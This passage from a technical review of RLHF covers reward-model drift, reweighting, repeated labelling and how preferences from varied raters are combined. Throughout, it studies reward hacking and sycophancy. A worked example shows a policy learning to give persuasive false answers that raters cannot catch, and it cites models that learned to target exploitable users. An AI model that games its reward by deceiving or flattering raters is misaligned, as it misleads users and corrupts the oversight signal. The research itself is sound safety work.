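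With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72.3% to 72.9% at a distance of 0.2. Accuracy rose by nearly 5 points on reasoning questions but fell by 2.5 on difficult chat questions. Average accuracy fell to 61% at a distance of 0.4, and to 46% at 1, the largest distance possible. Robust DPO still worked at larger distances, and its accuracy on one unfamiliar dataset rose from 61.1% to 64.4%. Robust PPO gained less than 2 points at its best setting and almost nothing at most others.

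All these figures measure how well a model ranks existing pairs of answers, not how well it writes them. The method also suits changes in prompts better than the drift that RLHF causes, because reweighting can't account for answers missing from the data. A strongly optimised policy may write almost nothing that the reference model would, and the shift could then be close to the distances at which robust training broke down.

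### Reweighting old labels

Another option is to make old comparisons more relevant to the current policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the observation that a reward model with limited capacity can't be accurate everywhere. It fits best where its data are dense, so even unlimited data from the original policy may leave it wrong about the current one. Their correction gives each comparison the weight

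$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

which is large when the current policy has become more likely to write both answers. They retrain the reward model with these weights, then continue training the policy with the KL penalty measured from its current position.

With a 1-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, the method achieved a 74% win rate against the dataset's reference summaries, compared with 63% for PPO and 44% for DPO. With a Qwen chatbot, its win rate was 69.5%, compared with 66% for PPO and 68% for DPO. The method needs no new labels, but it needs the original policy's probabilities.

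Most of the gain may come from the moving KL reference rather than the reweighting. Raw weights vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. In a separate run on the summaries, PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with only the moving KL reference reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. So about two-thirds of the improvement came from letting the policy move further in stages. PPO with a weaker fixed penalty also improved, but less.

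### Repeated rounds of labelling

Repeated RLHF collects judgements on the answers that the policy now writes. A round has four steps:

1. The developer draws pairs of answers from the current policy.
2. Raters choose the better answer in each pair.
3. The developer trains a new reward model on these choices, usually together with those from earlier rounds.
4. The policy trains against the new reward model, and the next round begins.

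Collecting fresh labels catches errors that a drift penalty cannot identify. If the policy has learned to apologise constantly, the next round's pairs will be full of apologies, and raters can reject the responses that contain them.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with 1,000 prompts each. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model simulated the human rater. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so overoptimisation was easy to see. In the first round, the simulated rater's score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive beyond that point.

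Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, though training the reward model then takes more compute with every round. Using only the newest 1,000 comparisons also clearly beat the first round, which had the same amount of data, so the improvement must have come at least partly from labelling more relevant answers. Most of the gains had come by the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

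Restarting the policy from the first assistant each round was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. A better reward model doesn't easily repair a policy that a worse one has damaged, partly because the policy's answers have become less varied, which leaves fewer alternatives for training to reinforce.

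### Adapting without new labels

Two methods from 2026 try to avoid the cost of new labels by adjusting the reward model, or how much it is trusted, during training. Huang and colleagues, who also described the apologising policy, proposed R2M, in which the reward model takes the policy's internal activity as input along with its text. After each policy update, they retrain only the layer that outputs the score and a small module that combines the two inputs.

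With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, R2M reached a length-corrected win rate of 34.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.4% for the same training algorithm with a fixed reward model. On summaries, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also improved, from 72.3% to 78.6%, and Huang and colleagues report that R2M needed little extra time or memory. The internal activity seems to matter, because retraining only the scoring layer gave a win rate of 31.0% on AlpacaEval 2, and replacing the activity with random noise gave 25.4%.

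However, R2M uses its own scores to choose its training pairs, with the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser. If it overrates apologies, an apologetic answer will often win, and the update will raise the scores of such answers further. In the experiments, this didn't happen often enough to outweigh the gains, but R2M has no outside evidence to correct a confident mistake.

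SignCert-PO leaves the reward model alone and changes how much the policy learns from each score. Many training algorithms score several answers to a prompt and compare each score with the group's average. The difference, called the advantage, determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely, so an error that flips its sign pushes the policy the wrong way. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip the sign:

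$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}.$$

Here $A_j$ is the advantage, $h_j$ the reward model's internal representation of the answer, and $\bar h$ the group's average representation. Ono and colleagues multiply each update by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$. With ε = 0.5, an answer with Δ = 2 keeps 75% of its update, while one with Δ = 0.25 gets a full update in the opposite direction. In the experiments with the smallest model, they chose an ε that reversed 40% of updates.

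| Win rate against reference answers | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Chat, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary training (Dr.GRPO) | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Reward-model ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
| Best other baseline | 47.0% | 78.3% | 36.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

Across six settings, three of them with larger models, SignCert-PO performed best in five, and it took no longer per step than ordinary training. Its advantage was greatest when the reward model was small or was trained on little data. It still needed a KL penalty, because when the penalty's weight β was only 0.001, quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

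The weak baseline in the first column is somewhat suspect. Plain PPO reached 63% in the earlier experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, which used the same size of Pythia model and the same 8-billion-parameter judge. The algorithms, data and training lengths differed, but the earlier experiment also used a default KL penalty five times as strong. A stronger penalty might have achieved much of what SignCert-PO did. SignCert-PO also can't help when the reward model has strongly learned a wrong preference, such as one for flattery, because the signs of the resulting advantages are hard to flip.

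### How fresh labels can teach persuasion

In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the simulated rater's scores were the ground truth, so the policy couldn't mislead the rater and every new label improved the reward model. Human raters can be misled, and the reward model then learns their mistakes from the new labels.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give each of three answers to a prompt, and β is 0.5. The original data happened to contain few persuasive false answers, so the reward model underrates them.

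| Answer | True quality | Raters' judgement | Score before relabelling | Score after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Endless apologies | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Persuasive and false | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

Before relabelling, the optimal policy apologises 98% of the time. Raters reject the apologies, and the new reward model matches their judgement exactly. But a sample of 2,000 answers would also include about 13 instances of a persuasive false answer, which raters like because they can't tell it is false. The old reward model had missed this preference, so the policy rarely gave that answer. After the next round, the policy gives it 87% of the time. Average approval rises from 0.03 to 1.85, while average quality falls from 0.01 to −0.75.

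The models that Williams and colleagues trained became harmful this way within a few rounds of fresh ratings. Restarting from the first assistant was the most reliable choice in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, but it wouldn't prevent this, because the pooled comparisons preserve whatever raters have already rewarded.

A strong KL penalty slows the policy in learning to give persuasive answers, but also, equally, in learning to give better ones. A more selective safeguard is to include questions with known answers in every labeling round, and to stop collecting ordinary labels if raters begin to accept more of the policy's wrong answers.

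## Feedback from more varied people, and how it is combined

Most early RLHF data came from small groups of raters, such as InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors. Developers might recruit more varied people to cover more kinds of prompts, to catch mistakes that one group would miss, or to represent people who disagree.

Covering more prompts partly helps with distribution shift. People in different circumstances ask different things, so their prompts fill gaps in the reward model's data. But new prompts don't show how raters would judge the answers that the policy moves towards during training.

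More varied raters help against manipulation because some catch mistakes that others miss. A rater who knows Brazilian tax law can reject a confident error that fools everyone else, but if the ratings are pooled, the others can outvote that rater. Suppose raters who don't know the subject choose a false answer over a true one 70% of the time, and those who do know it choose the false answer 5% of the time. If a tenth of the raters know the subject, the false answer still wins 63.5% of comparisons. The true answer wins a majority only when more than about 31% of raters know the subject, so it would be better to send such questions to people who can answer them.

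Raters can disagree about what is good even when they are well informed and the reward model predicts their judgments perfectly, because the true quality of an answer differs from person to person. A single reward model still has to give that answer one score.

### What a single reward model does with disagreement

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines how reward models combine preferences that depend on hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. The paper proves that if every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer.

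The Borda count can favour an answer with a lower average value. For example, if 60% of raters slightly prefer A to B and the other 40% strongly prefer B, A wins even though B may have the higher average value.

| Answer | Value to 60% of raters | Value to 40% of raters | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |

If raters always pick the answer they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons and its learned reward is 0.41 points higher. If the reference model gives each answer half the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives A 98% of the time, and the average value to users falls from 0.77 to 0.61.

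Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money.

A better algorithm can't fix this in general. If the 60% had valued B at 0, the comparisons would have been the same, but A would have had the higher average value, 0.6 against 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value from such data. Borda count does recover it when people's values differ only by random noise with the same distribution for every answer.

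The ranking also depends on which other answers raters see. If the comparisons include an answer C that everybody values at 0.5, A beats C 60% of the time and B always beats it, so A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 70%. B now gets the higher reward, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Real raters are less consistent than this. They waver between answers they value almost equally, which helps. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry formula and picks answer 1 with probability $\sigma(s(u_1-u_2))$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the answers' values to that person and $s$ is how sharply they choose. (The paper's symbol for $s$ is β, but it isn't the KL weight.) At $s=5$, the 60% in the example who prefer A pick it only 62% of the time, while the others almost always pick B, so B wins 62% of all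 comparisons. A wins again only if $s$ is above about 16.

### Predicting a range of rewards

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of rewards for each answer instead of one score. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\tau$, and the chance that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\tau_a^2+\tau_b^2}}\right),$$

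where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed ladder of scores. Unlike the disagreement in an ensemble, which ideally shrinks as the models learn more, this spread remains however much data the developer collects.

In the example, A wins 60% of the time against both B and C, even though B always beats C. This makes sense if A's value varies a lot between people, so the model can learn that A is the divisive answer. A developer can then choose answers by a low percentile of their values instead of the mean, which favours B. With data on only A and B, the model couldn't learn which answer is divisive, because swapping their standard deviations leaves the formula's result unchanged.

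Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input doesn't show which criterion a rater used. The test used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, and paired each prompt with one harmful and one safe answer.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
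|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean and spread, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, ladder of scores, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

All of the improvement came from using the low percentile. Without it, the two distributional models preferred the harmful answer slightly more often than the ordinary model did, at 30.5% and 32.1%. The method also detected that the data mixed two standards. The answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in reward for the separate datasets, but 53% for the combined one.

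The experiment scored fixed pairs of answers and didn't train a policy. A trained policy might have found harmful answers whose predicted scores had a misleadingly narrow range. Choosing answers by their 1st-percentile score also suits jailbreaks better than most disagreements. On a religious or political question, it would probably favour bland answers that nobody minds.

### Who rates, and what they can choose from

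*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to recruit widely and record who gave which feedback. In it, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the answers. All the participants spoke English, and the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

The instructions participants received seem to have mattered at least as much as who was recruited in widening the range of prompts. Asking participants to raise something controversial, or something important to their values, substantially changed the topics of conversation. Identity also had some effect. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel. But people from different backgrounds wrote prompts on every topic.

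The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. Groups made up only of men, white people or people over 45 tended to leave everyone else worse off. In the US sample, 100 white participants chose better for the population on average than 100 representative participants did, but non-white people were worse off. No choice could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model was a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others.

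Varied raters can't express their preferences if all the answers they see are alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers written to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Their preferences varied widely within every country, but the range of English answers from 21 language models covered only 41% of these preferences. When four answers were sampled in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time.

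Asking one model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised that figure to 60%. Zhang and colleagues then trained models towards particular values on PRISM's prompts. Models trained with PRISM's original answers beat their starting versions only slightly more often than chance, while those trained with the more varied answers won about 70% to 90% of comparisons, for both traditional and secular values. A language model both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from varied answers but doesn't measure how satisfied people would be.

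Their dataset, Community Alignment, uses the new sampling method. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement directly.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Collecting feedback from more varied people does little for a minority if a single reward model averages their preferences with everyone else's. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) showed this with two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy rose to 72% for the first group and fell to 42% for the second, which is worse than guessing.

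Their method finds the groups without being told who belongs to which. It assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats. The policy then maximises the reward of the group it serves worst:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. In the earlier example, A is worth 0 to its worst-off group and B is worth 0.9, so this rule picks B.

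In the ten-to-one experiment, ordinary RLHF produced a policy that beat the starting model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. For the max-min policy, the figures were 57.5% and 60%. It raised the minority's figure by 15 points without lowering the majority's, perhaps because the two groups' preferences were fairly compatible. GPT-4 also judged the responses, and there were only 50 test prompts, so small differences mean little.

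When preferences conflict more sharply, max-min can greatly reduce average value. Suppose one answer is worth 0.9 to 99% of people and 0.4 to the rest, while another is worth 0.5 to everyone. Max-min picks the second, which lowers the average from 0.895 to 0.5. Bradley-Terry rewards also have no natural zero, so subtracting a constant from one group's rewards can make it the worst-off group without changing its preferences. A developer has to decide how to compare the groups, and a group that understands the rule has a reason to exaggerate its complaints.

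### Voting rules and vetoes

Nash learning from human feedback drops the single reward altogether. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons, averaged over all raters. To compare it with RLHF, Gölz and colleagues use distortion, which is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a method achieves. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

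$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

which is about 2.5 at $s=5$. Nash learning reaches this limit given enough data. For large $s$, the worst case for ordinary RLHF is at least about twice as bad, and a limit on KL divergence can make it grow exponentially with $s$.

These are worst cases, and Nash learning does not fix the example of A and B, because if raters always pick what they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons and Nash learning also picks A. Its guarantee also covers only the population average. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found that the same voting rule, when used to choose between language models, can favour models that do very badly for some groups. They propose a version with more reliable results across raters.

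*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list the developer draws up in advance. This is difficult because groups overlap. A young French woman belongs to at least three but can receive only one answer, and ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, most with very little data. The algorithm keeps a separate policy for each group and blends those that apply to the user. The amount of data it needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups still require more data.

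They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. Distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. That group therefore got about 93% of the value of the best single choice for it, up from 78%, and every other group gained as well. However, the test had only four options, far fewer than a chatbot's possible answers. The method also requires knowing which groups a user belongs to, and the gains are largest when members of a group want similar things.

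Another way to protect minorities is to let any group veto an answer, but the vetoes may rule out every answer. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) compares two versions of a chatbot. The strict version answers harmfully on 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless requests. The lenient version answers harmfully on 1% and refuses 2%. Suppose one stakeholder accepts at most 0.5% harmful replies and another accepts at most 5% needless refusals. The first would require the strict version in at least 62.5% of conversations, while the second would allow it in at most 30%. The paper therefore looks for the mixture of versions that violates the stakeholders' demands least.

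### Rewards for individuals

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues against combining preferences because every way of combining them favours somebody. But one person supplies very little data. The median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. A reward model trained only on one person's comparisons would have to extrapolate almost everywhere, so personal rewards make distribution shift worse.

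Personal reward models therefore also use data from other people. In *One Adapts to Any* (2026), each user's reward is a weighted mix of two shared reward functions, so a few comparisons are needed only to set the weights. Progress has been modest. *P-GenRM* (2026), which also uses ratings from similar users, improved average accuracy over the best earlier method by 2.8% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.0% with a 70-billion-parameter one. On *Personalized RewardBench*, the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% accuracy in every domain.

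The best test with real people suggests that personalisation adds little to varied data. The PRISM-X experiment by Kirk and colleagues trained one model only on everyone's pooled ratings and another that also learned a short code for each participant. Participants rated the personalised model just 1.5 points out of 100 above the pooled one. A third model, given a description of the participant in its prompt, scored 3.6 points below the original Llama model, largely because its answers were shorter. The training ratings were two years old by then, but 92% of participants said their written preferences from that time still applied.

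### Whether variety protects against flattery

Varied raters can correct a bias only if they don't share it. The PRISM participants were about as varied as any group whose ratings have been used to train a language model. Training on their ratings still made the models more sycophantic, perhaps because people who disagree about religion or politics all like being told they are right.

Community Alignment gives some reason for optimism, since its raters favoured agreeable answers much less than the raters for HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when users made unsupported claims about themselves, Community Alignment's raters even favoured the less agreeable answer, by 7.7 percentage points. But it isn't clear that the variety of raters explains this. The raters were also trained, and the dataset's answers were written to differ in values, which may have left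 less difference in agreeableness. In 70% of pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable.

It may matter more that some of the judges have something to lose from the flattery. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model list the other people affected by a user's request for advice, then simulate whether each of them, and the user, would accept various answers. For example, if someone asks whether to let an AI write their conference reviews, the researchers whose papers are under review get a veto. Training then favoured answers that everybody accepted over answers that anybody vetoed.

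The models' endorsement of statements of intent to cause harm fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. When Reddit users had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 34.1% of the time, down from 75.0%. For general advice, the gap between the models' and people's endorsement rates fell from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points. No real stakeholders took part, so the method depends on how well the model simulates them. It also can't create a training pair when the vetoes rule out every answer.

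*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a model can match a population's overall range of views and still be sycophantic, agreeing with each user. If 60% of users hold an opinion and the model always agrees with whoever is asking, 60% of its answers will support that opinion, so it will appear to represent users perfectly.

Personal rewards make this easier, because they let the policy learn what works on each person. Suppose one user in ten prefers a flattering answer to a frank one 95% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 40% of the time. Flattery then wins 45.5% of comparisons in the pooled data. Starting from an even split, the optimal policy for a reward model fit to that data flatters everyone 14% of the time at β = 0.1. With perfectly learned personal rewards, it flatters the susceptible users almost always and the others less than 2% of the time.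 Total flattery falls to under 12%, so a developer who looked only at the average would see an improvement.

Pooling lets the majority outvote everyone else, which is why it protects the susceptible minority here and also why it fails the students who need Pell Grants. Without that protection, a model can learn to target exploitable users, as one did in experiments by Williams and colleagues. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving user profiles out of the prompt when a task calls for correcting the user. A developer could similarly limit personal rewards to tone and level of detail, and use a shared reward to score whether claims are true. This division is harder in personal advice, where deciding how frank to be is a large part of deciding what to say.
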